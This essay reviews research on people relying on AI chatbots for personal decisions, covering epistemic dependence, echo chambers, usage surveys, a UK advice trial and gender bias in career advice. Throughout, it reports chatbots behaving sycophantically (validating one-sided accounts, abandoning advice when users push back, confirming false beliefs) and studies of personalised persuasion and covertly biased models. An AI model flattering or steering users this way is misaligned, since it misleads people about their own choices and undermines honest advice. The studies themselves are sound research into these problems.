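# Relying on AI Chatbots for Personal Decisions, and Whether It Narrows the Views People Meet

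## What dependence and narrowing mean

More than a billion people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Some people ask them about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, where to put their savings, or whether to resign. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to run experiments on how such advice affects the people who take it. One worry is that users come to depend on the chatbot for judgments they would once have made themselves. Another is that the advice narrows the range of views they meet, so that they become more certain of what they already thought, hear less from people who would disagree, or make the same decisions as everyone else.

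Suppose a bookkeeper who has spent nine years at one firm cannot stand her new manager. One evening she tells a chatbot that she has had enough and has about five months of savings, and asks whether she should quit. A long, confident reply arrives within seconds. She may or may not hand in her notice the next morning. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal questions, opens with almost the same question as hers, about taking "a career risk by quitting my job".

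### When relying on an adviser is reasonable

The bookkeeper has relied on something else for a judgment she has not checked and perhaps could not check. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, and John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody can do without it. He begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. With enough effort he could get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

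Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. On his account, a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an adviser has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons are evidence that the adviser has done the enquiry the claim requires, not evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig thinks the layperson believes rationally even if they lack the training to repeat or follow that enquiry. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the idea that the layperson has no evidence for the claim, but agrees with Hardwig that people depend on one another for what they know.

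So the bookkeeper's dependence is not a fault in itself, but Hardwig also describes what would make it one. She cannot rationally defer to anyone unless she has some way of telling who has done the enquiry. She may rightly refuse to defer to an adviser who has a stake in the answer, acts in bad faith, or gives way to social pressure. Such flaws matter more to her than to a fellow expert because she cannot test the adviser's arguments and find the bias, as an expert could. Every chain of deference also has to end with someone who holds the evidence. If the chatbot recommends quitting because her message made it plain that she wanted to quit, she is deferring to herself.

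Cheng and colleagues also warn of a slower risk, that people who regularly let AI form their judgments could lose the ability to form their own. They do not measure this risk.

Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and only part of the bookkeeper's question is of that kind. An adviser may well know more than she does about how long people in her trade take to find work and whether five months of savings will cover the gap. But no expert has studied what she cares about, so an adviser has no such advantage in judging whether nine years of security are worth more to her than getting away from the manager. A single reply can mix the two and make the judgment about her values seem as authoritative as the factual answers.

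### Why chatbots agree too much

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the case warrants. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, since a good adviser would tell the bookkeeper that her sums are right if they are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also excludes warmth, politeness and genuine agreement, and its definition does not require a factual error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is narrower and studies agreement with a false belief. Under that definition, a chatbot that encouraged the bookkeeper without mentioning her savings would not be sycophantic,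 because she has said nothing false.

The usual explanation is how developers train these systems. A model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing (pretraining), then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In a later stage (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program learns to score answers as those people would, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. If the raters even slightly prefer answers that side with the user, the program will tend to give those answers higher scores.

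Shapira and colleagues show how training can then amplify a lean towards agreement. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have the larger multiplier on average. As an invented example, suppose the chatbot starts out agreeing half the time and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives that answer a score advantage of 0.2 under the standard formula. With β at 5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the chatbot now agrees 73% of the time, although raters only slightly preferred agreement.

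There is evidence that raters favour agreeable answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes a related case, a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

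Raters are probably not the only cause of sycophancy, though, and the newest work suggests they may not be the main one. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that the model they followed was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with the version just before that training.

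*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of sycophancy, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Across 13 versions of open models, even those that had only been pretrained shifted towards an answer when the prompt asserted it. These pretrained versions largely did not drop an answer they had given when the user objected, but every version with later training did. In the bookkeeper's case, the chatbot may lean towards quitting because she opened by saying she had had enough, and it may abandon cautious advice when she objects. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so applying their results to her case is a guess.

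Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and found that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often widest where the user was right. One exception is relevant to personal advice. When users made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the margin was slightly negative in a collection that sampled raters from five countries to capture varied values. How much raters favour agreeable answers seems to depend a good deal on who the raters are.

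Personalisation, which means giving the chatbot information about the user so that it tailors its replies, can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised such agreement by about seven points compared with the same question without a profile.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

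A bookkeeper who consults only the chatbot, and mostly gets her own view back, is in a position that philosophers first described in networks of people. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) distinguishes two structures that people often conflate. In an epistemic bubble, other relevant voices are missing, often by accident. For example, people choose Facebook friends because they like them, then get their news from those friends. In an echo chamber, members may hear other voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen's example is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who repeatedly told listeners not to believe the mainstream media.

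Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Hearing the missing argument can free someone from a bubble, but it may strengthen the beliefs of people in an echo chamber, because those they trust had predicted that outsiders would make that argument.

Nguyen writes about people and media, so applying the distinction to chatbots takes some inference. The bubble seems the closer fit. If a reply gives the bookkeeper four reasons to leave and never mentions the rent, a friend can easily fill the gap, because the reply has not taught her to distrust anyone. To produce an echo chamber, the chatbot would have to discredit the friend in advance, for instance by suggesting that people who urge caution envy her. That is possible, especially when a user complains about the people who might disagree, but omission alone is not enough to cause it.

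A bubble can do harm even without distrust, through what Nguyen calls bootstrapped corroboration. Another person's agreement is normally a good reason to become more confident, but not when that agreement was guaranteed. Someone who picks trusted advisers because they all favour the Paleo diet learns nothing about the diet from their agreement. A chatbot whose answer follows the user's leaning offers much the same kind of agreement, and the user may mistake it for a second opinion. The result can be overconfidence, which means being surer of a belief or choice than its accuracy justifies. A bubble alone is also enough to cause an echo chamber effect in the loose sense now common, in which a person's existing view grows stronger because what they hear mostly repeats it.

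### Three kinds of narrowing

Within the bookkeeper's conversation, narrowing means one-sidedness, where the chatbot raises more arguments for the option she leans toward than against it. Researchers can count the arguments on each side from a transcript.

Displacement is narrowing across advisers, which happens when she consults the chatbot and then consults fewer other people or sources. Her sister might have reminded her that she had said the same about her last manager, and a former colleague might have told her what it was like to leave. This loss can't be seen in a transcript of the chat, because she never had those other conversations.

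Homogenisation is narrowing across a population, in which many people become more alike because they get similar advice. Cheng and colleagues worry that if many people defer to the same few systems on similar questions, the companies behind those systems gain outsized influence over how people judge and live. No single user could notice homogenisation, because each has received only one answer, which may be a good one.

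These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a hundred people have roughly the bookkeeper's problem, with fifty leaning towards quitting and fifty towards staying. Each rates from 0 to 10 how likely they are to resign this month. Without advice, the first fifty average 8 and the second fifty average 2. Then all of them ask a chatbot that recommends finding another job before resigning, and the averages become 3 and 2. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) calls the gap between the average choices of people who started out leaning opposite ways divergence. Here the gap has shrunk from 6 points to 1, which is convergence, the opposite of an echo chamber effect. But a hundred people now have nearly the same plan. It is probably better than their original plan for most of them, but it may be worse for the person whose workplace is making him ill. And if the advice rests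 on a mistake about the job market, all hundred make that mistake together.

A flattering chatbot would push the averages the other way, perhaps to 9 and 1. Everyone would be surer, and the hundred people would differ from one another more than they did at the start.

Displacement doesn't necessarily follow either pattern. The bookkeeper may feel no need to ring her sister after a careful, balanced answer, but ring her right away after a gushing one because she doesn't believe it.

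### Judging a choice that has no correct answer

Whether the bookkeeper decided well is harder to establish than any of this. Most research on reliance on AI has used tasks with a verifiable answer, such as coding or factual questions, where over-reliance means following a wrong answer. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a question about leaving a job can't be checked this way. The answer depends on her values, on circumstances that keep changing and on information nobody has yet. Researchers often can't even tell from conversation records whether the user took the advice. A researcher who came back a year later could not compare the life she chose with the one she gave up. Asking whether she is satisfied does not solve the problem, because flattery may also have raised her satisfaction.

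Researchers therefore measure things closely related to the quality of a decision. Conlon and Schwardmann use some tasks that have a correct answer and others that depend on the participant's own preferences. They can test accuracy only on the first kind. On the second, they can record how far choices moved and how confident people felt, but both measures can be interpreted in more than one way. Two groups can converge on a choice that suits neither. Higher confidence in a personal choice does not by itself establish overconfidence, since there is no accuracy to compare it with; the bookkeeper may be surer because the reply pointed out something true.

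The size of any effect also depends on the comparison condition, which is what the other participants got. It might be a critical chatbot, a neutral one, a web search, or nothing. Suppose that people in the bookkeeper's position end up 60% sure of their choice with no advice, 65% sure after using an ordinary chatbot, and 45% sure after using one that researchers have instructed to challenge them. Researchers would find that the ordinary chatbot raises certainty by 20 points if they compared it with the critical one, but by only 5 if they compared it with no advice. Both figures are correct, but 15 of the 20 points come from the critical chatbot making people less sure.

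In real data too, how bad an ordinary chatbot looks depends on what it is compared with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a number-guessing game in which 5.9% of people who used an ordinary chatbot found the hidden rule. Among people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, 8.4% found it, which is not a significant difference. Among people who saw random examples, 29.5% found it, five times the rate with the ordinary chatbot.

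Conlon and Schwardmann make this point about an experiment on personal conflicts that compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one. The design can show whether the chatbot's manner matters, but researchers would need a group that uses no AI to find out whether people would have done better without it. Even that comparison may not match ordinary life, because a bookkeeper without a chatbot would usually search the web or ring her sister. A control group that gets no help cannot show whether the chatbot served her better than those sources would have.

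## How often people ask a chatbot for a verdict

About one in ten adult American internet users has recently asked a chatbot for advice on a personal matter. That estimate combines two results from a national survey in May, reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In the previous six months, 27% of adult internet users had used AI for at least one of seven social or personal purposes, most often amusement. Of those users, 38% had asked for advice on matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. People under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to have used AI for at least one of the seven purposes.

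The true figure may well be higher, since people who ask about a diagnosis or a pension may not count that as a question about "life choices". The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half used chatbots, a quarter used them daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Good Morning America reported from the same survey that 20% used them for medical advice.

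Personal advice is a small part of what people use chatbots for. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, a count that excludes requests for facts or general opinions. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, work and careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The bookkeeper's question about quitting belongs to the second most common group.

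### Asking for a verdict and asking for help

She could ask for a verdict by typing "Should I quit?", or for help in reaching her own by typing "What should I have in place before I quit?" Cheng and colleagues built their study around this difference, and they call the first kind of request using the chatbot as an oracle. They divide personal questions into four tasks, each with one role in which the chatbot supplies the judgment and another in which it helps the user judge. The sample prompts below are theirs.

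| Task | The chatbot supplies the judgment | The chatbot helps the user judge |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
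| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

Cheng and colleagues count only explicit requests. If the bookkeeper just describes her awful day, they don't record a request for a verdict or for help, even if she hopes for one or the other. They also leave out business letters, fiction and factual questions.

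The typology classifies how people word their questions, which is an imperfect measure of how much they depend on the answers. People ask a friend whether a manager's criticism was unfair, and hardly ever what factors might affect its fairness. They then treat the friend's answer as one opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question may treat its reply the same way.

Cheng and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label the prompts, and two people checked a sample of 219. The model had labelled 120 of these as requests for a verdict, and each checker agreed with about 94 of those labels. The labels for individual roles were less reliable. One checker accepted only 9 of the 30 "interpreter" labels and the other accepted 14, although they placed many of the rest under another verdict role.

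### Verdicts in public and donated conversations

The public data contain about 68,000 prompts. Most come from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that Cheng and colleagues had filtered for personal content. The rest come from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026 that includes the users' ages. Even after filtering, only 18% of the WildChat prompts were personal questions of the kind in the table, compared with 38% in ThoughtTrace.

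How often people asked for a verdict depended on the task. When they were trying to understand someone or judge right and wrong, they asked for one in more than 90% of their questions. When they were choosing what to do, they did so in about 45%, and asked for options slightly more often. Ordinary English may explain part of this gap, since "Does she like me?" is the most natural way to ask about another person's feelings, while "What are my options?" is a normal way to ask about a choice.

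In WildChat, the overall share of verdict requests did not change significantly over time. Among personal questions, interpreter and evaluator requests became more common and strategist requests became less common. When Cheng and colleagues measured each role as a share of all prompts instead, only the rise in interpreter requests remained significant, and their labelling model was worst at identifying that role.

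Chat histories donated by 52 Americans give better evidence of a rise. They contain 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and about 22% of these were personal questions. The first three months contain 82 messages from three people, while the last three contain 23,714 from all 52, so a simple trend line could reflect new people joining. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared each person with their own earlier behaviour. The odds that a personal question asked for a verdict rose by a factor of 1.40 a year. If half of someone's personal questions asked for a verdict one year, that increase would bring the share to about 58% the next.

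These people's total messages doubled each year, and their requests for verdicts grew slightly faster. Verdict requests did not become a significantly larger share of everything they typed, partly because they asked for less ghost-writing. The chatbots also improved greatly over those years, and the donated histories cannot separate the effect of that improvement from a change in the users.

In ThoughtTrace, users aged 34 and under asked for verdicts significantly more often than older users, as did men compared with women, and weekly users of AI compared with occasional ones. Younger people also asked more often among the 52 donors, but the difference fell just short of significance in so small a group.

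The donors were not typical users, because Cheng and colleagues accepted only people who regularly asked a chatbot about personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Personal questions made up 22% of the donors' messages, while Anthropic's figure for guidance is 6% of conversations. The difference is partly explained by how donors were selected and by the study's definition of personal questions, which includes questions about other people's motives and requests to draft messages.

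### What people believe about their own use

Before seeing any analysis, the donors ranked the roles in which they had used AI over the previous six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. When a verdict role was among a person's three most frequent in the data, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the helping roles. As a group, the donors ranked "decision-maker" third, but it was first in the data.

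Some of this gap may come from the questionnaire, which described the deliberator role as helping "me get more information to make a judgment". That could cover almost any conversation with a chatbot, so people may have chosen it for questions that the labelling model classified differently. Still, 92% of the donors agreed that the analysis of their history was accurate, and many were surprised by it. One wrote that they had known their use was heavy, "but not 66% of the time!"

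Not everyone who was surprised regretted their use of AI. Of the 52, 25 said they used it about as much as they wanted and 23 said they used it too much. Nineteen said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts, but nobody checked whether they did. People gave mostly practical reasons for asking. AI was available when they needed it (81%) and faster or easier than asking a person (65%), but 58% also said it felt less judgmental.

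### Why people ask chatbots for verdicts

We can learn little about chatbots from requests for a verdict if people ask everyone the same blunt questions. Cheng and colleagues tested whether they do in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They asked 520 people to discuss a real decision they were unsure about, such as whether to apply for a job that felt like a stretch. About half talked to one of three AI models, labelled as AI. The comparison group talked to one of the same models playing a human, and were told that it was another participant.

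People asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages to the labelled AI and in 11.1% of their messages to the supposed human. In the AI group, 65% of people made at least one such request, compared with 51% in the comparison group. Of the 254 people in the comparison group, 68 found the supposed human somewhat or very unbelievable, but the difference in requests remained significant without them. The label may not account for the whole difference, because a model playing a human also writes differently. To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues looked at each participant's second message, sent after a single reply, and found a similar gap, with requests in 16.9% of these messages in the AI group and 7.9% in the comparison group, though that one reply could still have influenced the message. Even so, people seem readier to ask a machine to decide than to ask a stranger. The experiment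 did not test how readily they would ask someone they know, such as a relative or an old colleague.

Participants stated which way they were leaning before and after the conversation, and the group that asked for verdicts more often shifted by almost the same amount as the other group. Across the whole sample, people who asked for at least one verdict shifted more than those who asked for none. However, they may have been easier to persuade because their views were less settled to begin with, so this doesn't establish that asking for a verdict caused the shift.

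A chatbot's manner may also affect how often people ask it for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues labelled 95,405 messages from 1,015 people in a three-week experiment on sycophantic advice. Verdict requests made up 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that affirmed its users, 5.5% to one that challenged them and 4.4% to a balanced one, a difference of about one message in a hundred. Flattery alone cannot explain this, since the challenging chatbot drew just as many requests as the affirming one. Both gave more verdicts than the balanced chatbot did, and people plausibly ask for more opinions when a chatbot gives firm ones. Requests rose significantly over the three weeks only among users of the affirming chatbot, but a direct comparison of the three trends found no difference between them.

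Cheng and colleagues did not follow people after they read the replies, so someone who asked whether to leave a partner and ignored the answer counts the same in their data as someone who acted on it.

### How Claude answers

Anthropic's analysis also covers the chatbot's replies. The company used a version of Claude to grade whether the chatbot in the guidance conversations was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and kept its praise in proportion. The company's examples of failure include telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", which would apply directly to the bookkeeper.

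By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

Users also pushed back on Claude more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that trained models abandon answers when users object, though here people may just push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude already tends to agree.

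These figures cover only Anthropic's chatbot, and Anthropic used its own model to judge the conversations. It did not measure how often another chatbot, or a friend who had heard the same one-sided story, would have agreed. It found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

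### The severe cases

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could do more serious damage. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, again using Claude models as graders, to see whether each could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person went on to think or do.

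Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. On a service with a hundred million conversations a day, though, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate reached about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% for software development. A user who regularly asks the chatbot what to do, or whether they are a good person, can count as a moderate case, so the 8% partly measures how often people ask for verdicts rather than how often verdicts hurt them. The graders were also better at getting close to the right level than at matching it exactly. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's on a scale with only four levels.

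The detailed summaries describe something close to Hardwig's worry about people deferring to themselves. When users risked forming false beliefs, it was usually because the chatbot sycophantically validated what they said, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Users typically looked for confirmation, received it and built on it. When the question was a moral one, users nearly always asked outright for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed the answer.

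Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they appeared to have done something that went against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no particular reason to report it to the chatbot.

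In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. But it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

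## Whether people follow the advice: a British trial on careers, health and relationships

Transcripts rarely show what people do after they close the chat, so Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) questioned people again two to three weeks after a conversation for their paper *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. About 75% of the people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said they had followed its advice, as did about 60% of a comparison group who had only talked about a hobby.

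### How the trial worked

In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, chose to answer questions about their health, relationships or career. The questions helped them settle on one issue. The first career question was "Do you feel badly treated by your colleagues or line manager?", and the bookkeeper would have said yes. Each person then spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time.

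Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, the chatbot had instructions to help with the person's issue. The instructions differed in three ways, with one group for each combination. They either stressed safety or barely mentioned it, asked for concrete steps or allowed any advice, and included personal information about the user or left it out. The ninth group, used for comparison, discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up.

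A second model checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore shows how readily people follow mostly sound advice, but not whether they would have noticed bad advice.

### How many people followed the advice

Across the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The rate was 73.0% for people who discussed health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers, and only the gap between health and careers was statistically significant. Luettgau and colleagues do not explain why all three figures are below the overall rate, so the order of the topics is probably more informative than the exact rates. Career advice may take longer to act on, since finding a new job within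 three weeks is harder than starting to go to bed earlier.

Personalisation made a small difference. When the chatbot had the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the issue, 77.7% of people reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suspect it could be larger in ordinary use, because a commercial chatbot may remember dozens of earlier conversations. Asking the chatbot to give concrete steps or to stress safety did not reliably change how many people followed its advice.

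People also seemed about as willing to follow advice when more depended on it. A model rated the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. For the bookkeeper, asking her manager for a meeting would score low and resigning would score high. More than 60% of people reported following the advice even when the model rated the stakes as high or very high.

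Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, which is somewhat stronger than their data allow. Estimated reliance fell slightly as the stakes rose, and the plausible range for that trend only just included zero, so people may have been a little more cautious about higher-stakes advice. Most of them had also raised fairly low-stakes issues. Reliance did vary with the severity of the problem, as distinct from the stakes of the advice. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems and least likely to follow it about the most severe ones, though even then 62% said they had followed it.

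### Why the comparison figure is so high

Nearly 60% of people who had chatted about a hobby said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot gave advice often, at about 0.4 pieces per exchange, although nobody had told it to. The definition of advice was broad and included suggesting a game the person might enjoy. Many people probably followed suggestions like this because trying a new game is easy and pleasant.

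The hobby group therefore shows how often people say they acted on a chatbot's suggestion when little depends on it, but not how many would have made the same changes without a chatbot. Some of those who talked about their health would have booked a doctor's appointment anyway. The trial also had no group who took the same problem to a friend, so we cannot use the 75% figure to judge whether people follow chatbots' advice more readily than each other's.

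The figures also rely on self-reports. Participants may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The hobby group could make the same errors, so comparing the groups removes some of the problem, but people may feel more pressure to report progress on a personal problem than on a hobby. The yes-or-no measure can also count people who followed only a small part of the advice. If the chatbot gave the bookkeeper ten suggestions and she only updated her CV, she could truthfully say she had followed its advice.

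### Why following advice is not yet dependence

A person who follows advice may have checked it first. Someone who has slept badly for months can see for herself that talking to a doctor makes sense, so she isn't relying on the chatbot's judgment in the sense that worried Hardwig. Conversely, the bookkeeper might accept a chatbot's claim that her manager is jealous of her but do nothing about it. In the trial she would count as not having followed its advice, even though she depended on the chatbot for that belief.

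Luettgau and colleagues arranged a single conversation and did not study whether people came to need the chatbot or asked fewer friends afterwards. They also did not record which option people were leaning towards beforehand, so they could not test for an echo chamber effect.

Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which would be unexpected if the chatbot only repeated their own plans. A score for the chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. But when the researchers later split that score into its parts, people were more likely to have followed the advice if the chatbot had flattered them or sought their approval. These correlations don't establish a cause, because a person who is eager to change may both receive more praise from the chatbot and be more willing to act.

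Younger participants, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, but that may be because they brought problems that were easier to solve.

### Whether people felt better

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later. The paper describes this as advice temporarily reducing well-being. However, talking about a hobby had cheered people up for a while, so the gap alone does not show that the advice made anyone feel worse.

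At the follow-up, people given personalised advice were slightly better off than those given advice without personal information, but no better off than those who had talked about a hobby. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who had not, and this was just as true in the hobby group. Perhaps people with the energy to take up a suggestion were already starting to feel better. Scores on short depression and anxiety questionnaires got noticeably worse for roughly 6% to 8% of participants, with similar rates in every group.

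In the trial, talking to a chatbot about a personal problem had no detectable lasting benefit or harm compared with talking to one about a hobby. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, we can't tell how they would have felt without one.

### Changing a decision without a better opinion of the adviser

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, avoided relying on memory by recording decisions before and after the advice. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. Each company came with real market data and arguments for and against it, and there was no correct ranking.

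The AI argued for one of the six possible orders, which the experimenters assigned in rotation regardless of the participant's own ranking, so any pull towards it was not sycophancy. They also varied two kinds of personalisation. For some participants, the AI matched its style to their personality. For some, it tied its arguments to their job, income, household and values, for example by telling them "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The experimenters compared these personal arguments with those of the same AI, given the same evidence and assigned an order in the same way, but without the personal profile.

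With the personal arguments, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 points compared with 0.98, on a scale where two opposite rankings are 4 points apart. Matching the AI's style to the user's personality had no reliable effect.

People who heard the personal arguments did not rate the AI detectably more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable than the comparison group did. But on seven-point scales, they rated the advice as more tailored to them (5.57 compared with 3.39) and felt more influenced by it (5.20 compared with 4.46). Noticing the influence evidently did not cancel it. A company that only asked its users whether they trusted the chatbot would have missed the change in their decisions.

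Participants who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards it, even though they judged its ranking less correct. This was partly because they had more room to move. When Rahman and colleagues measured movement as a share of the distance available, those who started further away no longer moved more.

There are reasons to be cautious about the jump from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and the personal arguments did not detectably change how far these ratings moved towards the AI's favourite. A small change of mind may be enough to swap two companies in a ranking. Participants risked no money, and no group ranked the companies twice without talking to an AI, so some people may have changed their rankings simply because they looked again.

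The design also helps explain why personalisation had a much larger effect here than in the British trial. Rahman and colleagues told their AI to argue for a fixed answer and to connect every reply to a fact about the user's life, then measured the result within minutes. In the British trial, GPT-4o had personal information but was not told to argue for a particular answer, and participants were asked weeks later what they had done. An ordinary chatbot is probably more like the one in the British trial, unless a company uses it to sell something.

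The experimenters spread the six rankings evenly, so their AI pushed people towards different rankings. If a popular chatbot argued for the same ranking with everyone, the same technique would make users' rankings more alike, and each user would have heard a different, personal reason for the ranking.

### Career advice

Anthropic found that people often ask Claude about their careers, but there is little direct evidence on whether chatbots narrow the careers people consider. Most relevant studies examine what chatbots recommend or how people feel after using one, and do not count the options people had in mind before and after using it.

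The largest of them, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), concerns job negotiations. The researchers sent 80,000 requests to four models about candidates with identical qualifications, changing only the first name and pronouns to indicate a man or a woman. All four models recommended a higher target salary for the man. The average gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594.

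The models also ranked 25 terms a candidate might negotiate. They gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to company shares and relocation help for men. In a smaller set of 6,000 open-ended requests, 80% of mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women, although the requests gave no information about anyone's family. A separate group of 500 Americans rated how strongly each term was associated with breadwinners or caregivers, and the models' priorities followed those ratings closely.

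If the bookkeeper asked how to negotiate with a new employer, she might therefore get more advice about flexible hours, while a male colleague with the same CV got more about shares, and neither would see the other's advice. This would homogenise advice within each gender while widening the difference between the two. It differs from sycophancy because the models inferred preferences that nobody had expressed.

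Born and colleagues argue that it is discrimination to apply a group average to someone who has not said what she wants, even if women value flexibility more on average and the models are making a reasonable guess. They did not test whether people act on the advice.

Such differences may appear even when users don't state their gender. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that signs of race, gender and age in a person's writing influenced models' answers in several areas, including salaries.

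People can absorb a slant of this kind. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. Some students worked without AI, some with a model instructed to consider only the graduate's experience and skills, and some with a model secretly instructed to favour gender stereotypes. With the biased model, 71% of the plans recommended an occupation stereotypical of the graduate's gender, significantly more than in either of the other groups.

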